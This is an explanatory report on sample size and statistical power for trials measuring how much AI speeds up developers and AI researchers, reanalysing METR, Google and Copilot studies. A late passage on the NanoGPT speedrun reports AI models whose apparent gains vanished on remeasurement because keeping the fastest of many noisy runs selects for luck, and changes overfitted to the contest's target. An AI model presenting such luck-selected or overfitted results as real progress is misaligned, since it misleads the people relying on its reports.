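Makers of generic drugs routinely face this problem, because they must show that a new version delivers nearly the same dose to the body as the original. *Evaluation of the Highly Variable Agomelatine Pharmacokinetics in Chinese Healthy Subjects* calculates the sample size for such a test of an antidepressant. With the same limit on the allowed difference in total exposure to the drug, the trial would need 62 volunteers if the two versions were identical, 108 if they truly differed by 5%, and 242 if they differed by 10%.

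The required sample depends on the speedup that the trial is supposed to measure, which makes planning difficult. An optimistic guess can make a very small trial look sufficient. *A clinical study of efficacy and safety of the Carry Life UF* describes a planned trial of a dialysis device that had to remove at least 250 mL more fluid than standard treatment. A pilot with eight patients suggested an advantage of 574 mL, and the formula gave a sample size of 3. If the true advantage were 350 mL, the same formula would give 22.

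This is another reason to state both multiples, as in "80% power to confirm a speedup above 1.5x if the true speedup is 2x". Medical researchers often don't make clear how they chose the difference used in their power calculations. Bishara checked 30 recent randomized trials, 28 of which had published power calculations. Nine of those calculations used the difference the researchers expected, four used the smallest difference that would be acceptable, and 15 did not clearly justify the number.

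A team can use one trial to check several thresholds. Suppose a trial with a standard error of 0.079, the same as METR's, finds a speedup of 2.2x. Its confidence interval runs from about 1.9x to 2.6x, so the team can conclude that the speedup is above 1.5x and below 3x, but can't tell whether it is above 2x. These conclusions are all correct whenever the interval contains the true speedup, so checking more thresholds doesn't require a stricter significance level. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, make a similar argument about medical trials that use one interval to check both whether a new drug is better than an old one and whether it is not much worse.

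They also warn that careless work can make it easier to show that a difference is smaller than some margin. In an uplift trial, anything that makes the two arms more alike, such as engineers secretly using AI on AI-disallowed tasks, would help support the conclusion that the speedup is below 2x. A company that prefers to stay below a threshold would benefit from running its trial badly.

### What a trial of a given size can detect

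Often a team already knows how many tasks it can afford. It can then turn the formula around to find the smallest detectable speedup for any R₀:

R = R₀ × exp(2.8 × standard error)

Here exp converts a logarithm back to a multiple. For METR's standard error of 0.079, the factor is about 1.25, so a trial that precise can reliably detect a 1.25x speedup against no speedup. For the trial to have 80% power to confirm a speedup above 2x, the true speedup would have to be at least 2.5x (2 × 1.25), and for the same power to confirm one below 2x, it would have to be at most 1.6x (2/1.25).

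If the true speedup is between 1.6x and 2.5x, a trial like METR's is therefore more likely to be inconclusive than its 80% power suggests. At a true speedup of 2.2x, it would have about a 23% chance of confirming that the speedup exceeds the threshold. The table shows how the 1.6x to 2.5x range narrows as the trial grows, for a σ of 0.62.

| Tasks per arm | Smallest detectable speedup against 1x | Confirms "above 2x" if the truth is at least | Confirms "below 2x" if the truth is at most |
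| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 1.63x | 3.27x | 1.22x |
| 50 | 1.42x | 2.83x | 1.41x |
| 100 | 1.28x | 2.56x | 1.56x |
| 200 | 1.19x | 2.38x | 1.68x |
| 400 | 1.13x | 2.26x | 1.77x |
| 1,000 | 1.08x | 2.16x | 1.85x |

The first few dozen tasks help most. Doubling each arm from 25 to 50 tasks lowers the true speedup needed to confirm "above 2x" from 3.27x to 2.83x. Increasing each arm from 400 to 1,000 tasks adds 1,200 tasks to the trial but lowers the needed speedup only from 2.26x to 2.16x. With a σ of 1.0, even a trial with 200 tasks per arm could confirm "above 2x" only if the true speedup were at least about 2.65x.

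The same calculation applies to METR's later study. Among developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI reduced completion time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. This is a speedup of 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x). The interval's width implies a standard error of about 0.14, so this part of the study could reliably detect only speedups of about 1.5x or more. If the true speedup was 1.22x, the chance of a statistically significant result was under 30%.

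Doyle warns that readers easily mistake a lack of significant effect for evidence of no effect. That would be a serious error here, because the interval includes both a slight slowdown and a speedup above 1.5x. For the newly recruited developers, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. This part of the study was precise enough to detect a speedup of about 1.2x.

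Both confidence intervals include 1x, so they leave open whether AI helped at all. They exclude 2x, which would rule out a 2x speedup if random error were the only source of error. But METR believes the estimates are probably too low, because developers held back some of the tasks where they expected AI to help most. More tasks chosen in the same way would have narrowed the intervals without correcting any such bias.

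## When AI helps some tasks and researchers more than others

The sample sizes so far assumed that AI speeds up every task by the same proportion for every researcher. In practice, AI might write a plotting script in a minute but not help find out why a training run diverged, and some researchers will benefit more than others. This variation makes "the speedup" ambiguous and can greatly increase the number of people a trial needs.

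Numbers below without a named source are calculations. Unless stated otherwise, they assume independent tasks, a task noise σ of 0.62 in both arms, 5% significance and 80% power.

### Which average the threshold refers to

Suppose each of a team's tasks takes an hour without AI. AI makes half of them 10 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Average | Calculation | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- |
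| Mean of the multiples | (10 + 1)/2 | 5.5x |
| Geometric-mean speedup | √(10 × 1) | 3.2x |
| Total-time speedup | (1 + 1)/(0.1 + 1) | 1.8x |

The team has passed a 3x threshold if we take the arithmetic or geometric mean of the speedup multiples, but its speedup in total time is still below 2x.

The total-time speedup describes how much sooner the team would finish a fixed list of work. In this example it cannot exceed 2x, because half the work still takes as long as before. If AI made the easier half 100 times as fast instead of 10, the geometric mean would rise from 3.2x to 10x, but the total-time speedup would rise only from 1.8x to 1.98x.

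The mean of the multiples measures how much output grows if people spend equal time with AI on both kinds of task. Two hours would then produce 11 finished tasks instead of 2, but the extra output is only useful if the team needs ten times as many of the easy ones. People do shift their work this way to some extent, and some developers in METR's later study said that AI agents had changed the types of tasks they attempted. But the mean of the multiples would be a poor basis for a rule. If AI made one task in a hundred 1,000 times as fast and did nothing for the others, the mean would be 11x, but the team would save only 1% of its time.

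Becker and colleagues set out to measure the ratio of average times, which corresponds to the total-time speedup, but their regression on log times estimates the geometric-mean speedup. According to their paper's appendix, the two agree when the noise is independent of both AI and the forecast. The average time in each arm is then higher than the typical time by the same factor (about 1.2 for log-normal noise with a σ of 0.62), so the factor cancels in the ratio of averages.

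Uneven effects violate the condition because they add noise only to the AI-allowed arm. In the example, log times with AI would form two clusters 2.3 apart, which would raise the noise in that arm from 0.62 to about 1.3. The regression would estimate a geometric mean speedup of roughly 3.2x, while the true total-time speedup would be 1.8x. A trial would need about 60 tasks per arm to show that the total-time speedup is below 3x, but about 5,900 per arm to show that the geometric mean speedup is above 3x, because 3.2x is so close to the threshold. The larger trial could correctly show both.

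A team that cares about total hours can divide the average time in one arm by the average in the other, which Becker and colleagues did as a check. This gives long tasks more influence, so the result is noisier. If the noise is log-normal, this method needs about 22% more tasks than averaging logs when σ is 0.62, and 72% more when σ is 1.0. The simple ratio also ignores the forecasts. Poisson regression, which models the average time directly, can adjust for them and still estimate the ratio of averages.

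### Why more tasks can't replace more people

Variation in speedup between people matters even when everyone agrees on the average. Effect spread, written τ, is the standard deviation of the true log speedup across people. If the typical speedup is 1.5x and τ is 0.3, about two-thirds of people have true speedups between 1.1x and 2.0x.

Suppose *J* people each do *m* tasks in each arm.

1. The difference between one person's two average log times varies around that person's true log speedup with a variance of 2σ²/*m*.
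2. The person's true log speedup varies around the average for all staff with a variance of τ². Added together, the variance of one person's result is τ² + 2σ²/*m*.
3. Averaging over *J* people divides this by *J*.

The variance of the trial's estimate is therefore:

τ²/*J* + 2σ²/(*Jm*)

The standard error is the square root of this. Giving each person more tasks shrinks only the part that contains σ, so even with unlimited tasks, the standard error can't fall below τ/√*J*. The team would then know exactly how much AI helps the participants, but not how much it helps the colleagues who did not take part.

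This sets a minimum number of people for each speedup, even if each person could do unlimited tasks. The table shows how many people are needed to distinguish each speedup from 1x in that case.

| True speedup | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1x | 35 | 78 | 139 |
| 1.2x | 10 | 22 | 38 |
| 1.5x | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 2x | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The smallest entries are too low, because a real trial has to estimate τ from the same few people. Using the t-distribution to account for this raises the number of people needed to detect a 1.5x speedup from 5 to about 7. If each person does 10 tasks per arm instead of unlimited tasks, and τ is 0.3, the normal approximation gives 8 people for a 1.5x speedup and 145 for 1.1x.

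As with tasks, the number of people needed depends on the ratio between the threshold and the true speedup. If the threshold is 2x and the true speedup is 1.8x, a trial needs at least 64 people when τ is 0.3. A research group of 20 could work for years without establishing whether the speedup for researchers in general is below 2x.

The next table divides 200 tasks among different numbers of people, again with a τ of 0.3.

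| People | Tasks per person in each arm | Standard error | Smallest detectable speedup against 1x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20 | 0.160 | 1.57x |
| 10 | 10 | 0.129 | 1.44x |
| 20 | 5 | 0.110 | 1.36x |
| 50 | 2 | 0.097 | 1.31x |
| 100 | 1 | 0.093 | 1.30x |

If five people did 1,000 tasks between them, the smallest detectable speedup would be 1.48x, whereas ten people doing 200 tasks between them could detect a smaller one. Psychologists face the same choice when they decide how many trials to give each participant, and *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* concludes that adding people gives the greatest power. The gain from adding people levels off, and going from 50 to 100 barely helps in this example because by then most of the error comes from task noise.

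How evenly people share the work also matters. If one person in a ten-person trial does half the tasks and every task has equal weight, the lower limit on the error is the same as for a trial with about 3.6 people.

The τ²/*J* term is smaller for a company that only wants to know about its own researchers. If it has 60 and picks 30 at random, the term is half as large, because the trial covers half of them. If all 60 take part, the term disappears. For an AI company with a small research staff, including nearly everyone may be more practical than guessing τ.

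### Randomizing tasks or people

The variance formula assumes that each person does some tasks with AI and some without. If a trial randomly assigns people rather than tasks, each person uses AI for all their tasks or for none, so the team has to compare different people.

Suppose people's general speed has a standard deviation of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale, so that people are commonly 1.5 times as fast or slow as a typical colleague. These differences largely cancel when everyone works in both arms, as in METR's 2025 trial. When each person works in only one arm, a few fast people can make AI look better or worse than it is.

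In a trial where 20 people each do 10 tasks and τ is 0.3, randomizing tasks within each person gives a standard error of 0.11, and the smallest detectable speedup is 1.36x. Randomizing people instead raises the standard error to 0.22 and the smallest detectable speedup to 1.86x. This second design would need about 80 people to match the precision of the first.

Good forecasts can remove some of this disadvantage. But even if they accounted for every difference in participants' general speed, the 20-person trial could detect only speedups of 1.44x or more. Half the participants would never use AI, so the trial would measure its effect on only ten people.

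METR has considered randomizing each developer rather than each task because developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but it acknowledges that this design has less power. The design also prevents developers from applying what they learned from AI on one task to a later task where AI is not allowed. These benefits may justify the loss of power in some trials, but a team that chooses this design should expect to recruit several times as many people.

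### What earlier trials achieved

The first well-known trials of AI coding tools assigned each person to work with or without AI. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. In May and June 2022 they recruited 95 freelancers to write a simple web server in JavaScript and gave 45 of them access to Copilot. They paid people more for finishing faster, from $20 for taking over two and a half hours up to $160 for finishing in half an hour.

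In each arm, 35 people completed the task and the survey. Those with Copilot took an average of 71 minutes, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken without it, which is a speedup of 2.3x. People often cite this figure without its confidence interval, which runs from 21% to 89% less time, or a speedup of 1.3x to 9.1x. The trial was good evidence that Copilot helped with this task, but the interval was too wide to show whether the speedup was above or below 1.5x, 2x or 3x.

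In the Google trial by Paradis and her colleagues, 48 engineers had AI tools and 48 did not. Each had to add a message-logging service to an existing change of 474 lines of code. Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114. The trial's paper, *How much does AI impact development speed?*, reports a 21% reduction in time after adjusting for the engineers' seniority and habits. Converted from a log scale, the interval for that estimate runs from a 0.97x to a 1.7x speedup. The unadjusted difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but the adjusted one was not (p = 0.086).

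The paper also reports a standard deviation of 0.69 for log completion times, a more reliable figure than the minimum of 0.54 calculated earlier from the spread in minutes. With 96 people, the standard formula gives a standard error of 2 × 0.69/√96 = 0.14, which matches the paper. A trial with this error can detect a speedup of about 1.5x. The paper describes the trial as adequately powered for its main effect, which is true if the effect is as large as the one Peng and colleagues found. If the true speedup was the estimated 1.27x, however, the power was only about 40%, and reaching 80% would have taken about 130 people per arm.

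*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, had similar difficulties. It combined experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, with 4,867 developers in total. It measured output instead of time, mainly by counting pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review). Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests per week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

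Several things reduced the power of the Microsoft experiment, which had 1,746 developers:

- Microsoft assigned 1,130 of the developers by team, and the average team had 6.2 people. There were therefore only about 800 independent assignments.
- Output varied enormously. The control group averaged 0.86 pull requests a week before the experiment, with a standard deviation of 1.49, and in most weeks a developer completed none.
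- Only 8.5% of the AI group signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders months later raised this to 42.5%, but Microsoft gave the control group access soon afterwards.

Low uptake makes an effect especially hard to detect. If 42.5% of the AI group uses the tool, the difference between the groups is 42.5% of the effect on users, and detecting it takes about 5.5 times as many people as full uptake would. Cui and colleagues scaled the difference up to estimate the effect on those who adopted Copilot because of the experiment, but this also scales up the error.

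The estimated effect also varied between companies, from 18% at Accenture (standard error 19 points) to 27% at Microsoft (13 points) and 54% at the manufacturer (43 points). These errors are so large that the true effects could be the same or very different. Accenture abandoned another experiment after layoffs hit 42% of its participants. Including that experiment would lower the combined estimate from 26% to 21%.

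| Trial | Randomly assigned | Size | Speedup multiple (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peng and colleagues | people | 95 people, 70 in the comparison | 2.3x (1.3x to 9.1x) |
| *How much does AI impact development speed?* | people | 96 people | 1.27x (0.97x to 1.7x) |
| Cui and colleagues | people and teams | 4,867 people | 1.26x (1.06x to 1.46x), by output |
| Becker and colleagues | tasks | 16 people, 246 tasks | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |

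On the logarithmic scale, the interval from METR's 16 developers is about as narrow as the one from 4,867 developers at three companies. This shows how much precision a trial can gain by assigning tasks, timing them and using forecasts. But if τ is 0.3, METR would have to widen its interval by nearly 40% to apply it to similar developers elsewhere, and the wider interval would include zero effect.

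### When everyone does the same few tasks

The Copilot trial with freelancers and the Google trial each used a single task. This keeps differences in task difficulty out of the comparison but leaves open whether the result would hold for other work. The Copilot trial's task, writing a web server, is unusually easy for AI because so many examples are online. Testing more freelancers would have given a more precise estimate of the speedup on that task, but no information about other programming.

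Psychologists know this problem from experiments in which all participants respond to the same words or pictures. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, argue that conventional power calculations are wrong for such experiments because they ignore the random variation from the choice of words or pictures. Other pictures might have produced a different effect, just as other tasks might produce a different speedup in an uplift trial.

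The number of tasks limits precision just as the number of people does. Suppose the true log speedup varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.5, and everyone does the same 10 tasks. The standard error for AI's effect on this type of work then can't fall below 0.5/√10 = 0.16, however many people take part. If the true speedup is 1.5x, power can't exceed about 73%, and reaching 80% requires at least 12 different tasks. With only one task, the standard error is at least 0.5, so a 95% interval extends by at least a factor of 2.7 in either direction.

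METR's 2025 trial avoided this ceiling because developers brought their own tasks and nobody repeated anyone else's, so each additional task was a new one. Such a trial is still noisier when AI helps with some tasks more than others. With the same standard deviation of 0.5, it would need about a third more tasks than if AI helped equally with all of them.

METR lists fixed-task experiments among its options for future studies. In these experiments, developers can't choose which tasks to submit, and the team can check every solution against the same standard. But fixed tasks don't necessarily reduce noise, which was higher in Google's fixed-task trial (0.69) than in METR's trial (0.62). A company using fixed tasks would do better to write 50 and give each person a random handful than to give everyone the same three.

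### Evidence of uneven effects

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect of AI separately for each developer in METR's 2025 trial, and three-quarters appeared slower with it. The remaining quarter may have appeared faster only by chance, because the average developer did only about eight tasks per arm and each individual estimate had a standard error of about 0.32, nearly twice the average effect. If AI had slowed everyone by exactly 19%, about 71% of developers would have appeared slower and the rest faster by chance. If the true effect varied between developers with a τ of 0.3, about 66% would be expected to appear slower. A trial of 16 developers is too small to distinguish between these possibilities.

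AI did not slow the developers down on the third of tasks where they forecast the largest time savings, at least 33%. The less they expected AI to help, the more it slowed them, so they seemed to have some idea of where it would be useful. AI also appeared to slow them down more on kinds of work they knew well.

These patterns are plausible, but the trial wasn't large enough to confirm them. If AI made no difference to the top third of tasks, it must have slowed the others by about 30% to produce the overall result, a gap of only about 1.6 standard errors. Becker and colleagues describe the subgroup results as speculative. They examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. If none were true, testing 21 independent explanations at 5% significance would still produce at least one false positive about 66% of the time.

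Developers with more than 50 hours of experience with the Cursor editor seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, but this subgroup consisted of one person. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and belonged in the subgroup too. Including his tasks reduced the estimated speedup to roughly zero.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the public data from METR's later study, which had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and found that AI reduced completion time by 6% overall. The reduction was 12% (a 1.14x speedup) for tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% (1.05x) for the others.

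This is weak evidence that the two types of task differ. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimentation, partly because it produced a larger gap, and gives no measure of the gap's uncertainty. If σ is 0.8 and the tasks are split evenly between the types, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.11 on the log scale, which is larger than the gap itself (0.08). A new trial would need about 6,900 tasks per arm to detect a difference this small.

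TFD also estimated the effect for each developer, and the largest was a 25% reduction in time, or a speedup of 1.33x. Picking the largest of 57 noisy estimates normally exaggerates the differences between developers. With about seven tasks per arm, the luckiest developer would typically look about 2.7 times as fast with AI as the average developer, even if AI affected them all equally. TFD used a mixed-effects model, which reduces this problem by pulling uncertain individual estimates towards the average.

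The highest estimate was only 1.33x, which suggests that τ was modest in this sample. If true effects were normally distributed and everyone did the same number of tasks, a τ of about 0.2 would produce a maximum of roughly this size. This is a rough guess from a single published number, and METR believes that the developers who benefit most were the least willing to take part. A planning value of 0.3 therefore seems reasonable, but effects could easily vary more among AI researchers.

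### Why subgroup claims need far larger trials

Suppose a trial has 100 tasks per arm and the team wants to compare the speedup on coding with the speedup on data analysis. If half the tasks are of each type, each speedup estimate uses 50 tasks per arm, so its variance is twice that of the overall estimate. The variances add when one estimate is subtracted from the other, so the difference has four times the variance of the overall estimate and twice its standard error.

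In Google's trial, for example, the standard error was 0.14 for AI's overall effect and 0.29 for the difference in effect between engineers who coded at least five hours a day and those who coded less. The estimated difference was also 0.29, so the engineers who coded more might have benefited from AI much more than the others, or by the same amount.

If the difference between two subgroups is as large as the overall effect, detecting it takes four times as many tasks as detecting the overall effect. Subgroup differences are often smaller than that. If the overall speedup is 1.5x and the two groups have speedups of 1.36x and 1.66x, the difference is half the size of the overall effect on the logarithmic scale, so detecting it takes 16 times as many tasks, or about 590 per arm instead of 37. The trial needs even more tasks if one group is much smaller than the other.

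This may be why claims about who benefits from AI keep changing. Peng and colleagues concluded that less experienced programmers gained more, but the p-value was 0.063, and none of the eight characteristics they tested would be significant at 5% after a standard correction for multiple tests. Cui and colleagues also found larger gains among junior developers. In Google's trial, senior engineers seemed to gain more, though the difference was far from significant (p = 0.71).

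METR's returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and its newly recruited developers took 4% less. This difference is inconclusive, because it equals one standard error when calculated from the published confidence intervals (p = 0.32).

A company that wants to compare groups should therefore choose one or two comparisons before the trial and calculate the sample size needed to detect each difference. If a rule applies a threshold to only one group, such as research engineers, the company doesn't need to compare groups, but it needs the full number of tasks from research engineers. Adding 500 tasks by other staff would make the overall estimate more precise without showing whether the engineers had reached the threshold.

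## Task length and the cost of a trial in working hours

A trial with 37 tasks in each arm takes relatively few working hours if each task takes two hours, but a great many if each takes a month. The tasks in METR's 2025 trial averaged two hours, but a research project can run for weeks. Numbers below without a named source are calculations that, unless stated otherwise, assume a task noise σ of 0.62 and the same proportional speedup on every task.

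### From tasks to hours

Let *n* be the number of tasks in each arm, *L* the average time a task takes without AI, and R the true speedup. One arm takes *n* × *L* hours and the other takes *n* × *L*/R, so the whole trial takes:

hours = *n* × *L* × (1 + 1/R)

For example, a trial with 40-hour tasks would take about 2,500 working hours to distinguish a 1.5x speedup from no speedup. People would spend 1,480 hours on 37 tasks without AI and 987 hours on 37 tasks with it.

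| True speedup and comparison | Tasks per arm | Hours with 2-hour tasks | Hours with 40-hour tasks | Hours with 160-hour tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1x against 1x | 665 | 2,500 | 51,000 | 203,000 |
| 1.2x against 1x | 182 | 670 | 13,300 | 53,400 |
| 1.5x against 1x | 37 | 120 | 2,500 | 9,900 |
| 2x against 1x | 13 | 39 | 780 | 3,100 |
| 1.6x against 2x | 122 | 400 | 7,900 | 31,700 |
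| 3x against 2x | 37 | 99 | 2,000 | 7,900 |

A 160-hour task is about a month of work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) counts a month as 167 working hours, which makes a year about 2,000. The 203,000 hours in the top row are about 100 working years. The 9,900 hours for a 1.5x speedup would take 20 researchers about three months.

*L* has to be the arithmetic mean, because the occasional very long task still adds to the total working hours. With a σ of 0.62, a team that plans with the median will need about 21% more hours than it planned.

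For a fixed number of working hours, longer tasks make a trial less sensitive. METR's 16 developers spent about 490 hours on their tasks, and the trial could reliably detect a 1.25x speedup. With 40-hour tasks, the same hours would have covered eight or nine tasks per arm, and the smallest detectable speedup would have been about 2.3x.

A trial needs even more working hours if the speedup varies between researchers. If 20 researchers share the work and the effect spread τ is 0.3, detecting a 1.5x speedup takes 47 tasks per arm instead of 37. With month-long tasks, that is 12,500 hours in total, or nearly four months of full-time work for each researcher, and the company may be using a newer model by the time the trial ends.

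### Whether longer tasks are noisier

The table applies the noise of two-hour tasks to tasks 80 times as long. That could be wrong in either direction.

Suppose a 40-hour project consists of 20 two-hour pieces, each with a σ of 0.62. If the times of the pieces were independent, slow and fast pieces would mostly cancel out, and σ for the whole project would be only about 0.15. Two or three projects per arm could then be enough to detect a 1.5x speedup, and the total hours would hardly depend on task length. But delays in research are often connected, because a bad idea or a misunderstood dataset can slow everything that follows. If the times of any two pieces had a correlation of 0.5, σ for the project would be about 0.47, and the trial would take 1,400 hours. If long projects are noisier than short tasks and σ is 1.0, the trial would take 6,400 hours.

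Good data on how long AI research tasks take people are scarce. METR (2026) notes that most benchmarks of AI research ability report no human results, or only people's scores after 8 or 40 hours. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates that most medal-level results in machine-learning competitions take 4 to 64 hours of human effort, but it predicts those figures from the performance of AI models instead of timing people.

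The most relevant human figures come from METR's July 2026 study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Two of the most active contributors estimated that they had spent 5, 16, 25, 28, 28 and 40 hours on six record-breaking improvements. The standard deviation of the logarithms of these times is 0.74, almost the same as the 0.76 estimated for METR's two-hour tasks before adjusting for forecasts.

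This suggests noise doesn't fall much as tasks get longer, but six remembered times are very weak evidence. A 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 1.8, and all six projects succeeded.

*FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, compared experts' time estimates with actual times. The experts expected the tasks to take 8 to 16 hours, with an average of 12.5, but the tasks took 6.5 to 35 hours and averaged more than 18. Some of the shortest times came from analysts building a financial model similar to one they had just finished, so practice accounts for part of the range. A trial budgeted from the experts' estimates would have needed at least 44% more working hours than planned.

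A company planning a trial of long projects should probably not count on a σ below 0.62 unless its own records support it.

### Why research can't simply be cut into two-hour pieces

Because long tasks take so many working hours, the obvious solution is to divide them, as developers in METR's 2025 trial did with tasks of more than two hours. One developer told Becker and colleagues that the tasks were the usual ones but "sampled from the small end". The trial also excluded reviews of other people's code and design discussions.

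This may not matter much for bug fixes, but it matters more for research, because someone has to decide what to do before there is a two-hour task to assign. Chan and colleagues describe AI research as choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A list of short, well-defined tasks will mostly cover the middle of that process and leave out choosing the question, coordinating with other teams and much of the time spent waiting for experiments.

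It also leaves out many failures. Both NanoGPT contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. For one record, a contributor spent about 20 hours looking for an idea and about 5 hours tuning it. A trial that assigned "implement and tune this idea" as a task would cover only the last 5 hours.

Suppose AI makes the tuning three times as fast but doesn't help with the search. The trial would measure a 3x speedup, while the whole project would go only 1.15 times as fast. If AI instead made the search three times as fast and didn't help with the tuning, the trial would measure no speedup, while the project would go 2.1 times as fast. Trials that use short tasks can therefore overstate or understate the speedup on a whole project.

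Some of the work doesn't belong to any one project. One contributor estimated that he spent around 500 hours in a year thinking and talking about ideas for the speedrun. That is 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported working on each of the six records.

Splitting a project into smaller pieces can also change the work. The timed tasks behind METR's estimates of AI capabilities are self-contained, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. People given pieces of a project they have never seen will spend part of their time learning the background, and AI may be unusually good at helping with that.

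Keeping one researcher on all the pieces creates a different problem. If AI writes the code for the first piece and the second is AI-disallowed, the researcher may need extra time during the second piece to understand that code. This would make the speedup from AI look larger than it is.

A reasonable compromise is to run the trial on short tasks and separately record what share of researchers' time such tasks take up. Chan and colleagues propose software that tracks how researchers divide their hours, which could supply that share. If short tasks make up 60% of working time without AI and the total-time speedup on them is 2x, the speedup for all the work is at least 1.4x, assuming AI doesn't slow down the rest. It is at most 3.3x, the limit if AI cut the time for the rest to zero. This range is too wide to settle whether a 2x threshold has been met, but reporting it is more honest than applying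 the 2x speedup to all the work.

### Tasks that nobody finishes

Longer tasks are also more likely to go unfinished, which leaves researchers without a completion time. This was a minor problem in METR's 2025 trial. Apart from tasks they deliberately dropped, developers failed to complete 7 AI-disallowed and 6 AI-allowed tasks, and the slowdown was 21% among developers who completed everything. In its later study, METR found that some developers were less likely to finish tasks without AI, and one finished none of their AI-disallowed tasks.

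Benchmarks give an idea of how often people fail at harder work. HCAST is a METR collection of 189 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), 61% of people's attempts succeeded, and 79 of the tasks had no successful attempt. *Think Fast* (2026) collected 733 attempts at problems from 12 benchmark families, and 495 of the attempts succeeded. Both projects based their timings on the successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

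Dropping unfinished tasks from an uplift trial usually biases the comparison. Suppose a typical task takes 40 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, and the team stops work on any task after 60 hours. About 26% of the AI-disallowed tasks would be unfinished, compared with 4% of the AI-allowed tasks. Dropping them would remove mainly the slowest work done without AI, and the remaining tasks would show a speedup of 1.6x instead of 2x. Recording every unfinished task as 60 hours would give 1.8x, which is still too low. Adding more tasks would not fix the bias, because the same share would be unfinished.

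Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, handles this better. It treats an unfinished task as one that would have taken more than 60 hours. A common version, the accelerated failure time model, resembles METR's regression on log times. It finds the speedup that best fits both the recorded times and these lower bounds. The estimate depends on assumptions about the distribution of times, because nobody observes how long the unfinished tasks would have taken.

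A simpler option is to compare medians. In the example, more than half the tasks in each arm finish within 60 hours, so the medians are still 40 and 20 hours and the ratio is 2x. But medians vary more from trial to trial than averages of logs, so for log-normal times, a trial would need about 57% more tasks to reach the same precision.

These methods work best when the limit is fixed in advance. If a researcher gives up after 15 hours because a task looks hopeless, that task would probably have taken much longer than others still unfinished at 15 hours, and standard survival methods would underestimate its length. Some research tasks also have no completion time because the idea is wrong. The team then needs a rule for when a negative result counts as finished, such as when a reviewer agrees that the experiments are enough to reject the idea.

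### Fixing the time and measuring the result

A company can avoid unfinished tasks by giving everyone the same amount of time, say 40 hours, and measuring what they achieve. It then knows in advance how many working hours the trial will take. But the result is a score, not a speedup, and a 50% better score doesn't mean that people worked 1.5 times as fast. To convert the score into a speedup, the company needs to know how much an extra hour of work without AI improves the score.

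METR's NanoGPT study estimates how many hours of human work an improvement takes in one narrow kind of research. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut NanoGPT's training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes in 82 steps. The six improvements that METR asked about took 142 hours and reduced training time by a combined 9.8%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every step, then scaled those estimates up because they were about 37% too low for the six improvements with human figures. Its final estimate was roughly 16 hours of human work per 1% gain.

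At that rate, 40 hours of work without AI would produce a 2.5% gain. If people with AI achieved 5% in the same time, they would have done 80 hours' worth of unaided work, a speedup of 2x. This calculation assumes that each further 1% takes about the same number of hours. METR found that this number stayed stable while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, but it doubts that this would hold over a wider range. If gains instead grew with the square root of the hours, people working twice as fast would gain only 1.4 times as much, and a team that treated this ratio as the speedup would report 1.4x instead of 2x.

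Luck strongly affects the scores. Across the six improvements, the time taken per 1% gain ranged from about 4 to 53 hours. Suppose successes arrive at random, on average once every 24 hours, and vary in size as those six did. About 19% of people working without AI would have no successes after 40 hours. If AI made successes arrive 1.5 times as often, detecting the speedup would take about 64 people per arm, or 5,100 hours in total. That is twice the hours needed for the trial with 40-hour tasks in the table, so fixing the time doesn't necessarily save labour.

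Random variation in the measurements can also look like progress. METR let six AI models try to improve the training code on their own, at a cost of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR measured their solutions again. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so a model that tries many versions and keeps the fastest is partly selecting for luck. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions. If 650 equally good versions each had a random error of 0.3%, the best would look about 0.9% faster than average.

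Such selection could bias an uplift trial, because people with AI can try many more versions in 40 hours than people without it. The team should therefore remeasure every final result in both arms with fresh runs. It also needs someone to judge whether the improvements are useful. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains of roughly 1% and 1.5%, but the contest's maintainer would have accepted only the changes that produced about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's. He rejected some changes as too closely fitted to the contest's target.

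METR describes current AI agents as better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, so AI might make more difference to what people achieve in a fixed period of 8 hours than in one of 40. But the NanoGPT study did not include the newest models of the time, such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out.

The study had no group of people working with AI, so it can't show how much AI speeds researchers up. METR says an experiment comparing people with and without AI on this kind of problem would be very informative but difficult to organize. The speedrun's public record can't replace such an experiment because, as METR (2026) cautioned in an earlier analysis, it contains only ideas that worked, whether they came from people or AI.

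### What trials demand of companies

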